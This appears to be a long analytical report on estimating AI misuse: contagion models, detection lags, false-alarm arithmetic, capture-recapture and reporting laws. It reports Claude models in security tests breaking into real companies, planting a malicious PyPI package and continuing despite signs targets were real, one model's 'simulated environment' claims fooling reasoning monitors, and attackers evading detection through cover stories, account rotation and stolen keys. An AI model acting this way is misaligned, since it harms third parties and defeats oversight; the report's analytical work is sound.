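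The closest case outside the laboratory dates from October 2026. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that was recruiting other AI agents to mine cryptocurrency. This would be transmission in the full sense if each recruit then recruited others, but if the original agent did all the recruiting, the number of victims would grow roughly in proportion to time.

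AI could also make worms more dangerous without taking part in their spread. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* considers how AI might help people develop unusually powerful exploits for worms that destroy data. If such a worm spread undetected and then erased the data on every infected machine at once, infections would follow the exponential formula, but nearly all the harm would come in a single event.

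### Contagion or a shared cause

If 30 new misuse campaigns begin in the fortnight after a company releases a more capable model, the first few users may have shared their methods with the rest, or all of them may have been waiting for a better model. The total is the same either way, but stopping the first few campaigns would prevent many of the others only if the later users were copying the earlier ones.

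Statisticians can try to separate these explanations with a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event may trigger others. Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971, according to *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024), and researchers have since applied it to earthquakes, epidemics and crime. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026), which uses such models to study imitation among killers, gives the expected rate of events at time t as:

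λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tⱼ)

Here μ is the background rate, at which events would happen even without earlier ones. The sum covers all earlier events, at times tⱼ, and φ is how much each one still adds to the rate. Typically, φ is largest just after an event and then fades.

The total area under φ is the average number of events that one event directly triggers, so it corresponds to R. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) describes the model as a branching process in which new starting events keep arriving. If ten campaigns a month started independently and R were 0.5, the total would average 20 a month in the long run, because each independent campaign would lead to an average of one more through direct and indirect copying.

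The basic model treats every cluster that chance can't explain as contagion. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) adds a term for outside shocks, which are the publication of software flaws that attackers can exploit. In simulated attacks with a true R of 0.71 and frequent outside shocks, the model with the extra term estimated R at 0.69, while the basic model estimated it at 1.04. The basic model's error is serious because it puts R above 1 when the true value is below 1.

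Boumezoued and colleagues also fitted the model to a public database of real cyberattacks. Using a better list of software flaws nearly halved the estimated contagion, so the estimate depends heavily on which outside causes researchers include. For AI misuse, they would need to include at least the release dates of models and hacking tools, major news stories and growth in the number of users.

Clustering alone doesn't show whether one attack causes another. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) contrasts Hawkes processes, in which each attack makes further attacks more likely, with Cox processes, in which a common factor raises and lowers the rate of attacks but no attack causes another. Both can produce the clustering that researchers see in real data.

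The data also need precise dates. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* warns that grouping events over long periods can hide the effect of one event on the next. If copying takes days, as it did with the Shai-Hulud clones, monthly totals may be too coarse to show it. Public records of AI incidents typically give the date an event was reported rather than the date it happened.

Nobody appears to have fitted a Hawkes model to AI misuse. The closest work is by Abraham and colleagues, who looked for changes in the rate of incidents. They analyzed self-driving car incidents with a hidden Markov model, which assumes the rate switches between several unseen states. They analyzed deepfake incidents with an algorithm that finds the dates when the level or trend changed. After adjusting the deepfake counts for the popularity of eight public deepfake programs and the number of Google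 searches on the subject, they concluded that incidents had shifted to a new level and stayed there.

That approach can show when deepfake incidents became more common, but not whether one fraud led to another. So AI misuse still has no measured R or contagion-driven growth rate, and the factor of 63 is an illustration of what spread could do, not an estimate of current spread.

### Adaptation, central fixes and open weights

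Unlike viruses, attackers change their methods on purpose. Google disables the accounts and projects of the attackers it identifies, and SecurityWeek expects them to "move, adapt and carry on". Techzine reports that UNC6508, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, already runs open-weight models on hijacked computers so that commercial providers can't monitor it.

Banning a user is only partly comparable to isolating a patient, because a banned user can open another account, while a fully isolated patient infects nobody. If 60% of banned users came back after each ban, they would run an average of 2.5 campaigns each before giving up. A provider that assumed each ban stopped an attacker permanently would greatly overestimate its success.

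Adaptation also makes the detection probability, p, less stable. As a provider gets better at catching one kind of misuse, the remaining misusers are increasingly those who know how to avoid its checks. An estimate of p from past cases will then be too high for current ones, so there will be more undetected misusers than the estimate implies.

Providers can change a hosted model for every user at once, which no health ministry can do for a population. Banning accounts deals with attackers one at a time, much as blacklisting does, but a change to the model, like content filtering, can block a method even for attackers nobody has found. Google, for example, has deployed defences that make its models less useful to people who try to clone them by training other models on their answers.

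A central fix also violates the qⁿ rule's assumption that chains of infection end independently. Suppose a change to a model has a 50% chance of completely blocking a method. It then has a 50% chance of ending all the campaigns that depend on that method and model, whether there are 5 or 40. If each campaign had an independent 50% chance of ending, all 5 would end only about 3% of the time, and all 40 almost never. Seed size still affects how much harm happens before a central fix, but has little effect on whether the fix works.

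Such a fix helps only if the provider knows what to block, and it covers only that provider's models. Attackers can switch to another company's, which is one reason sharing information matters. Anthropic published its September findings partly to help other developers recognise similar misuse on their own platforms.

Attackers can also switch to open-weight models, which developers cannot change for every user after release. Suppose that 70% of campaigns use a hosted model and 30% use open weights. If a fix blocks every hosted campaign but half of those attackers move to open weights, 65% of the campaigns will continue, and the provider will see none of them.

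The closest biological parallel to the misuse of open-weight models is a disease that lives in animals. Doctors may contain every human outbreak of bird flu, but infected birds can still start another. Similarly, even if every current campaign using an open-weight model ended, someone could start a new one with a copy downloaded years ago.

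## How long AI misuse and other AI incidents go undetected

Misuse that spreads gets harder to stop with each week of delay, and even misuse that doesn't spread can go on harming people until somebody notices. AI companies rarely publish the dates needed to work out how long detection takes. The best dates come from accidents rather than misuse, in several 2026 tests where Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

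### From first use to publication

A typical case of misuse on a hosted model has six steps. Someone starts using the model to do harm, software flags the activity, and a reviewer looks at it. The provider then bans the account, tells victims or the authorities, and finally publishes the case. The detection lag here runs from the first misuse until a reviewer recognises it, because a flag is of little use until somebody reads it. The action delay runs from then until somebody stops the harm.

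Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives dates for most of these steps. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and authorities. The company published the case in November.

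Anthropic does not say when the group started, only that it avoided notice for long enough to launch its campaign. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. They were eventually detected because they kept this up for so long.

Ten days is quick for an investigation but slow compared with the attack. In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes approving the work. Because Anthropic banned accounts throughout the ten days, the delay before any one account was banned may have been much shorter.

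A ban doesn't always end the action delay. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's automatic filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the request came through a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic finished investigating and banned the accounts that same month, but the platform's operator was back within days.

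Publication takes longest. The same report, published in September 2026, covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public learned about some of them up to nine months after they were stopped. Anthropic told authorities and other companies about some cases sooner. Public incident databases add further delay.

### Dates in the threat reports

Most cases in these reports have no start date, and many have no detection date either. The table lists the most usable dates and some typical gaps.

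| Provider | Case | Earliest date given | Detected or stopped | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Espionage against about 30 organisations | None | Detected mid-September 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Paid network of about 70 fake news sites | June–July 2025 | Signs of coordination on 11 September 2025 | 6 to 15 weeks |
| Anthropic | Russian state-media articles about Moldova | Before 28 September 2025 | Stopped in December 2025 or later | At least 9 weeks |
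| Anthropic | Activist hacking European political groups | Spring 2026 | No date | About a month of activity |
| Anthropic | Software for a military drone swarm | Mid-May 2026 | Stopped by the end of August 2026 | At most 15 weeks |
| Anthropic | Platform used by virus researchers | None | Detected May 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | 14 October 2025 | No date, but published in February 2026 | Less than 20 weeks |
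| OpenAI | Romance scam run from Cambodia | None | No date | Unknown |

The OpenAI cases come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Its date for the Argentine campaign is when a set of Facebook pages was registered, but the people behind them may have started using ChatGPT earlier. Its date for the fake news sites is when most of their X accounts appeared. Anthropic does not make clear whether investigators noticed the coordination on 11 September or later found evidence from that day. The Moldovan figure assumes that a former editor was already using Claude when spreading false claims before the September election.

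Taken at face value, the dates suggest that these operations lasted weeks or months before anyone stopped them. But five cases that companies chose to publish are too few and too selective to give a reliable average, and most of the five figures are only limits on how long the operation lasted.

A few weeks without detection is long enough for a great deal of hacking. In one breach Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days. But a long delay in detection doesn't always mean much harm. The fake news network published at least 8,913 articles, though most of those Anthropic identified attracted few real readers.

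Some misuse goes undetected for a long time because it uses stolen access and so appears under a legitimate customer's name. The activist who hacked political groups used stolen keys to Claude for a month and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

AI providers found some cases only because an outsider tipped them off. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI began investigating a pro-Russian campaign in Africa after a lead from Meta. In such cases, how long a provider takes to detect misuse depends partly on how soon someone else notices and reports it.

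### A warning that OpenAI did not pass on

A provider can also detect a danger without telling anyone who could act on it. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in Canada. OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to the country's AI minister that human reviewers then considered whether to ban the account and tell the police. OpenAI banned it but didn't contact the police, because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

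On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the authorities after seeing conversations that described gun violence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

About eight months passed between the ban and the attack. Faster detection would have made little difference, because OpenAI did not refer the account to the police when it found it. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for referral and would now report the same account.

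The ban also failed to keep the attacker from using a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary doesn't say when either account was first used to discuss violence, so the detection lag is unknown for both.

### The break-ins during tests

The clearest record of a detection lag concerns unintended incidents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

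In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a private network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that the network was a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the real internet. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public products.

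In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It stole login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real but continued, in some runs because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. In another test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

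In the third case, Claude Mythos 5 created a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude had read that its fictional target would install a package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, so it gave the malicious package that name. Fifteen real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked login details that Claude used to get into the company's database.

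PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package in about an hour. Anthropic learned of it only in late July. Of the three victims, the first two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until the company told them. The same events can therefore go unnoticed for an hour by one observer, for weeks by another, and indefinitely by a third.

PyPI's quick removal of the package limited the number of installations, but Claude already had the login details it needed and worked on another malicious package until the session timed out. Only Anthropic or Irregular could have ended the test.

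Anthropic started its review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had searched 141,006 test runs and found all three break-ins. It notified the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest break-in dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. By the 7-1-7 standard for outbreaks, detection was months late and notification two days late, but Anthropic stopped the tests before it had confirmed the break-ins.

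The evidence had been in Anthropic's records since April, and investigators found it within two days of starting to look. The lag was therefore due more to how rarely anyone checked than to how hard the break-ins were to see. Seattle's early COVID-19 cases went unnoticed for a similar reason.

In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. It had used AI agents to search the records because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

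SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes that case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. The model then broke into an outside organisation's system, gained administrator access, collected more login details and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it had used up its computing allowance.

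Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training that had nothing to do with hacking. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

The rush to publish also affected Anthropic's explanation. In July, it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had dismissed evidence that their targets were real. It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which often carried on in experiments even when researchers gave it stronger evidence that it was on the real internet. Still, waiting six weeks for the better explanation would have left the victims unaware for longer, and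 Anthropic could correct its account afterwards.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Providers can't shorten the lag just by making their filters more sensitive, because misuse is rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million conversations, the filter would flag 90 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags would be correct.

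In general, if a share b of conversations is malicious, the filter catches a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then:

share of flags that are correct = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When misuse is this rare, the false positive rate f matters most. In the example, raising s from 90% to 100% would add only ten correct flags, while cutting f from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false ones. Even at that lower f, only about 8% of flags would be correct.

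False alarms lengthen the lag because someone has to review them. At five minutes each, 10,090 flags would take about 840 hours to review. If ten million conversations arrived every day, the provider would need about 105 reviewers working eight hours a day to keep up. With fewer reviewers, the queue would grow, and a correct flag could wait for weeks among the false ones.

One solution is a second automatic check, like Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read them. Suppose a second check in the example confirms 90% of the malicious conversations it sees and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so about 45% of the flags are correct. But the number of missed cases rises from 10 to 19.

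This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three break-ins found in July. The monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. If people who misuse AI can get past both checks with the same cover story, adding the second will catch few more of them.

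Another solution is to judge accounts instead of single conversations. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who has 20 conversations has about a 2% chance of at least one flag, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of three or more. Waiting for three flags would remove nearly all false alarms if they occurred at random, but they often won't, because a virologist or security researcher may set off the filter every day. This is one reason a provider may want to verify who such users are.

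Requiring more flags also delays detection. If a misuser disguises requests well enough that the filter flags only one conversation in ten, the first flag will come after an average of 10 conversations and the third after 30. At five conversations a day, waiting for the third flag instead of the first raises the average wait from two days to six. The two-sample rule for sewage testing involves a similar trade-off.

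People who misuse AI can evade a rule that counts flags per account by spreading their work across several accounts. According to Anthropic, the person behind a fake news campaign in Bangladesh rotated among 29 Claude accounts. Suppose that person had 30 conversations spread evenly over those accounts, and the filter caught one in ten. It would flag about three conversations, but no account could reach three flags because none would have more than two conversations. The provider would have to link the accounts before it could count the flags together.

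The same arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI set a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and many who write about violence are presumably writing fiction or expressing distress. A low threshold would send the police to many harmless people. OpenAI will sometimes miss a real threat because its threshold is high, but better evidence about each user would help more than changing the threshold.

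### Intruders in company networks

Nobody appears to have systematically measured how long AI misuse goes undetected. The nearest benchmark is *dwell time*, the time an intruder spends in an organisation's network before being detected. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes dwell times each year from the break-ins it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before.

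The median varies widely by kind of intruder. For spies, and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities, it was 122 days. Intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed undetected for nearly 400 days in some cases. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median largely to some intruders hiding for longer, often in devices such as routers that keep few records of activity. The rise therefore doesn't show that companies got worse at noticing ordinary break-ins.

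Intruders' motives explain part of the difference. A criminal who locks a company's files for ransom has to reveal the break-in to get paid, so a short dwell time in such a case isn't evidence of good detection. A spy, by contrast, wants to stay hidden. The same probably applies to AI misuse: a fraud victim eventually notices that money is missing, but a dissident under AI-assisted surveillance may never find out.

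Organisations found the first evidence of a break-in themselves 52% of the time in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. In the other 48% of cases it came from outside, so it isn't surprising that victims of the Claude break-ins had noticed nothing. Even fast detection can leave little time to act. Kutscher reports that when one group of intruders passed its access to another, the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

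These figures are at best a rough guide to AI misuse. A company looks for intruders on its own network, while an AI provider looks for a few bad customers among millions. The provider may see an attack being prepared but often can't see the attack itself, and it can't see what people do with private copies of open-weight models. The 14-day median also mostly reflects conventional hacking, since Mandiant doesn't think AI directly caused the breaches of 2025.

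### Why measured lags are too short

All these figures leave out the cases that nobody found. Suppose investigators only ever find 70 of 100 misuse campaigns, 40 of them after 10 days and 30 after 100 days. The median lag is 10 days among the 70 known campaigns but 100 days among all 100, because only 40 had been found before then. The 7-1-7 detection figures for outbreaks have the same flaw.

At the end of July, the longest known detection lag among the Claude break-ins was 12 to 16 weeks. The case that turned out to have the longest lag, six to eight months, had not yet been found. A study of detection lags published that week would have given too low a figure, even with every date correct.

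Growth makes the bias worse. Suppose half of all campaigns are detected after one month and half after seven, so the true average lag is four months. If the number of new campaigns doubles every three months, four times as many began one month ago as seven months ago. Of the campaigns detected this month, 80% will have a lag of one month, and the average lag will be only 2.2 months. Providers might think they detect misuse faster than they do because recent campaigns make up most of those detected.

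There is also an opposite bias, toward longer lags, because Anthropic published its most notable cases rather than typical ones. A request that a filter blocks at once is unlikely to be notable. Including all the blocked requests would lower the average lag, but we would learn little from them about the people who get past the filters, who make up the hidden population.

Recorded detection lags can also be too short, because investigators can date a case only from the earliest evidence that survives. Kutscher warns that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If an intruder arrived 400 days ago, those logs can't show when or how the break-in began. Investigators who counted from the oldest surviving entry would record a lag of 90 days instead of 400.

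Similarly, when an AI provider learns of a new kind of misuse, it can search for earlier cases only in conversations it has kept. Anthropic could search 481 million old transcripts this way. But some business customers use services that store no record of their conversations, and the platform for virus researchers used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

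## How much AI misuse goes unreported, and how the total can be estimated

Detection lags can be measured only for cases that someone eventually found. To learn how many cases go unrecorded, researchers need a nearly complete list to compare with the usual incomplete one. No such list exists for AI misuse, but California has one for collisions involving self-driving cars.

### Self-driving cars as a test of incident databases

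Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the entries on self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on news stories. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions in a month.

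Dividing one total by the other would not give a reporting rate, because the two records cover different things. The collision record includes scraped bumpers, which rarely make the news, and the database includes some incidents outside California. If journalists covered a steady share of collisions, the two counts should still rise and fall together, but their correlation was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.199.

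Small monthly counts explain part of the low correlation. Suppose collisions average ten a month, with a standard deviation of five, and each has a 10% chance of reaching the database. The database would then get about one incident a month, and random variation in which collisions reached it would limit the correlation to about 0.47. The actual correlation is well below that, so the share of collisions that reached the database probably changed over time. An analyst therefore can't estimate the number of collisions by multiplying the database's count by a constant.

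Abraham and colleagues also used each record to sort the months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which is effectively no agreement. In 54% of months the database had no incidents, although companies reported collisions in every one of those months. A regulator who chose responses based on the database's phases alone would often have chosen the wrong response.

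News-based records can also be late. Self-driving incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. But the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for much of that average. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. That may partly reflect how editors date these cases, since they can easily find out when a story appeared but not when somebody made the fake.

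Even when incidents are reported promptly, the counts can show a rise in risk late. The number of deepfake incidents in the database stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. After Abraham and colleagues adjusted for media attention and the popularity of eight deepfake programs, the upward shift appeared in March 2022, about a year earlier than in the raw counts.

This result is less certain than the one for cars because there is no compulsory record to check it against. The shift remained after changes to several settings, including how quickly old programs fall out of use, but every version relied on the same eight programs. If many people were already making deepfakes with other tools in 2022, the adjustment would make each use look riskier than it was.

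### What other counts leave out

AI providers see misuse that never reaches the news, but their published figures aren't totals either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It covered accounts with enough detail to classify the hackers' techniques, and didn't give the total number of bans or users. So 832 is a minimum for bans of this kind, and a poor guide to how common such misuse is.

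The share of these accounts that posed a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. A drop in the number of lower-risk accounts could also raise the share. If the first half had 33 higher-risk accounts and 67 lower-risk ones, and the second had 33 and 26, the share would rise to 56% with no increase in higher-risk accounts.

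Coverage also differs by region. African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026, as Iradukunda reports in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (2026). Nearly a fifth of the world's population lives in Africa. Lower AI use may explain some of the gap, but Iradukunda attributes much of it to weak monitoring. Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and other harms that are easy to see. A July 2026 report described how the terrorist group Boko Haram had used leading AI models extensively to plan attacks and design weapons. A database built on news stories can easily miss this kind of misuse.

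One entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described large groups of users. Neither the rise in entries nor the rise in cases is a good measure of how much the harm grew. The number of entries doesn't reflect how many people each one covers, and the rise in cases came almost entirely from a few broad statements that had no equivalent in the 2024 entries.

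### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, *capture-recapture*, works with lists of events. Suppose that the police in a city know of 60 AI-assisted frauds, banks know of 40, and 12 frauds are on both lists. The police know of 12 of the banks' 40 cases, or 30%. If they also know of 30% of all frauds, the total must be 60/0.3, or 200. In general:

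total ≈ (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

The two lists contain 88 different frauds between them, so this estimate implies another 112 that neither the police nor the banks know about.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of matches. With eight instead of 12, it would be 300, and with 16 it would be 150. For the original 12, a standard correction for small samples gives about 191, with a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265.

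That range allows for chance but not for connections between the lists. If banks urge their customers to call the police, there might be 24 matches instead of 12, and the estimate would fall to 100 even if the true total were still 200. If customers who get their money back from the bank don't call the police, there might be only six matches, and the estimate would rise to 400.

The estimate can be wrong even if the police and the banks never communicate. Suppose that half of the 200 frauds are large and half are small. The police learn of 50% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones, while the banks learn of 35% and 5%. The lists still contain 60 and 40 frauds, but we should now expect 18 matches, because large frauds are more likely to appear on both lists. The estimate would be 133, a third too low.

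Some misuse cannot appear on either list. If another 1,000 people in the city used private copies of an open-weight model to track former partners without their ever finding out, the estimate would still be 200.

Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports. A fraud that makes the news can easily enter both, while one that doesn't will probably enter neither, so using them as the two lists would produce a large overlap and an estimate that is much too low. A provider's list of banned accounts and a police list of complaints would be more independent, but harder to match, since the provider knows an account and the victim may know only a phone number. If analysts missed four of the 12 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

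Researchers can detect some of the dependence between two lists by adding a third, but no number of lists will reveal misuse that never appears on any of them. Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI misuse.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no misuse can still help estimate how common misuse is, as long as reviewers choose what to read at random. If one conversation in 1,000 were malicious, the chance of finding none in 3,000 random conversations would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Reviewers who find none can therefore conclude that misuse is probably rarer than that. The *rule of three* generalises this. If n random checks find no events, the upper 95% limit on the event rate is about 3/n. The same rule explains why the 5,270 negative samples from Seattle, discussed earlier, could not rule out a virus present in one sample in 1,800.

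If up to one in 1,000 conversations is malicious, a provider with ten million conversations a day could have up to 10,000 malicious ones a day. To lower that limit to 100 a day, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations and find no malicious ones. If they recognised only half of the malicious conversations they read, the limit would be 200 a day.

A random review that finds misuse is more useful, because the provider can also use it to estimate how much its filters miss. Suppose six of the 300,000 conversations are malicious, and the automatic filter had flagged only two of them. The provider could then estimate that it has about 200 malicious conversations a day, with a 95% range of about 70 to 440. Its best guess would be that the filter catches a third of them, although six cases are too few to be sure of that.

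At one minute per conversation, this review would take 5,000 hours. An AI reviewer would be faster, but a cover story that got past the filter might get past the reviewer too. The method also misses conversations that the provider doesn't store and any use of private copies of open-weight models. Still, for misuse of a hosted model, it would avoid the main weakness of the 832 banned accounts, which is that they include only people Anthropic caught.

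### Counting use as well as harm

If recorded incidents double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, people may be using it more, or victims and journalists may be reporting more of the harm. These three possibilities multiply:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × reporting rate

If records double while use grows by 50%, records per use grow by a third. The records alone can't show whether that increase comes from a change in harm per use, in the reporting rate or in both.

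An *exposure denominator* is a measure of how much a system is used, such as miles driven for self-driving cars. Dividing the number of incidents by it gives a rate. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles, which they could calculate only because mileage was reported, declined. The decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27, meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if there were no real change).

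The rate of misuse can fall while the number of victims rises. If a chatbot causes 20 harmful incidents in ten million conversations one year and 30 in 30 million the next, the rate halves but the number of incidents rises by 50%. A company deciding whether its safeguards work will care about the rate. People who respond to misuse also need the total, because seed size is a number of campaigns.

The right denominator is often unclear. A provider can count the conversations on its own service, but downloads are a poor measure for an open-weight model because one copy may handle a million requests and another none. For fraud with cloned voices, the number of potential victims may be a better denominator than the number of users. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating the number of potential victims from census data on age and surveys of how often people encounter scams.

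### Hidden cases without any spread

Even if AI misuse doesn't spread, most of it may have happened before anyone notices the first case. If each campaign has a 5% chance of being noticed, the first known case will on average be the 20th campaign, and there is only a 5% chance that it is really the first. The same 1/p rule applies to outbreaks, and it holds even if the campaigns are unconnected.

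Spread affects how much misuse occurs while someone is identifying a case. Suppose there are 20 campaigns at first and identification takes three months. If ten unconnected campaigns start each month, the total will rise to 50 on average. If the total doubles every month instead, it will reach 160.

Delays in detection also lower the reporting rate for longer when misuse is spreading. Suppose that people eventually detect 10% of campaigns, always six months after they start. If campaigns start at a steady rate, the records will include 5% of them after one year, because only half will be at least six months old, and 9% after five years. But if the total number of campaigns doubles every six months, the reporting rate will stay at about 5% for as long as that growth continues, because half of all campaigns will always be less than six months old.

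### What developers have to report

Compulsory reports gave a much more complete record of self-driving collisions than news coverage did. AI developers now have some reporting duties too, but these cover very little misuse. The table lists the main rules in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status | Misuse by customers |
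|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, organisations using them | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Originally due to apply from August 2026 | Covered if it leads to one of these harms |
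| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | The same harms | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 | Covered if it leads to one of these harms |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 | Only in extreme cases |
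| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Only in extreme cases |

Article 73 may take effect later than the table shows, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The narrow legal definition of "high-risk" includes systems used for purposes such as hiring or medical care, but would not normally include a general chatbot that someone uses to write phishing messages. Article 55 is more relevant to chatbots, but it covers only the providers of the most capable models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

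In California, most customer misuse falls far below the reporting threshold. State law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", as set out in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. Such an incident can be the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. None of these is ordinary customer misuse. The only other kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

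A $20 million theft using a cloned voice would not meet this test, and neither would the attack that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. The break-ins by Claude models during security tests probably didn't meet it either, since nobody was hurt. If California's rule for self-driving cars had covered only crashes that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, companies would have had no collisions to report.

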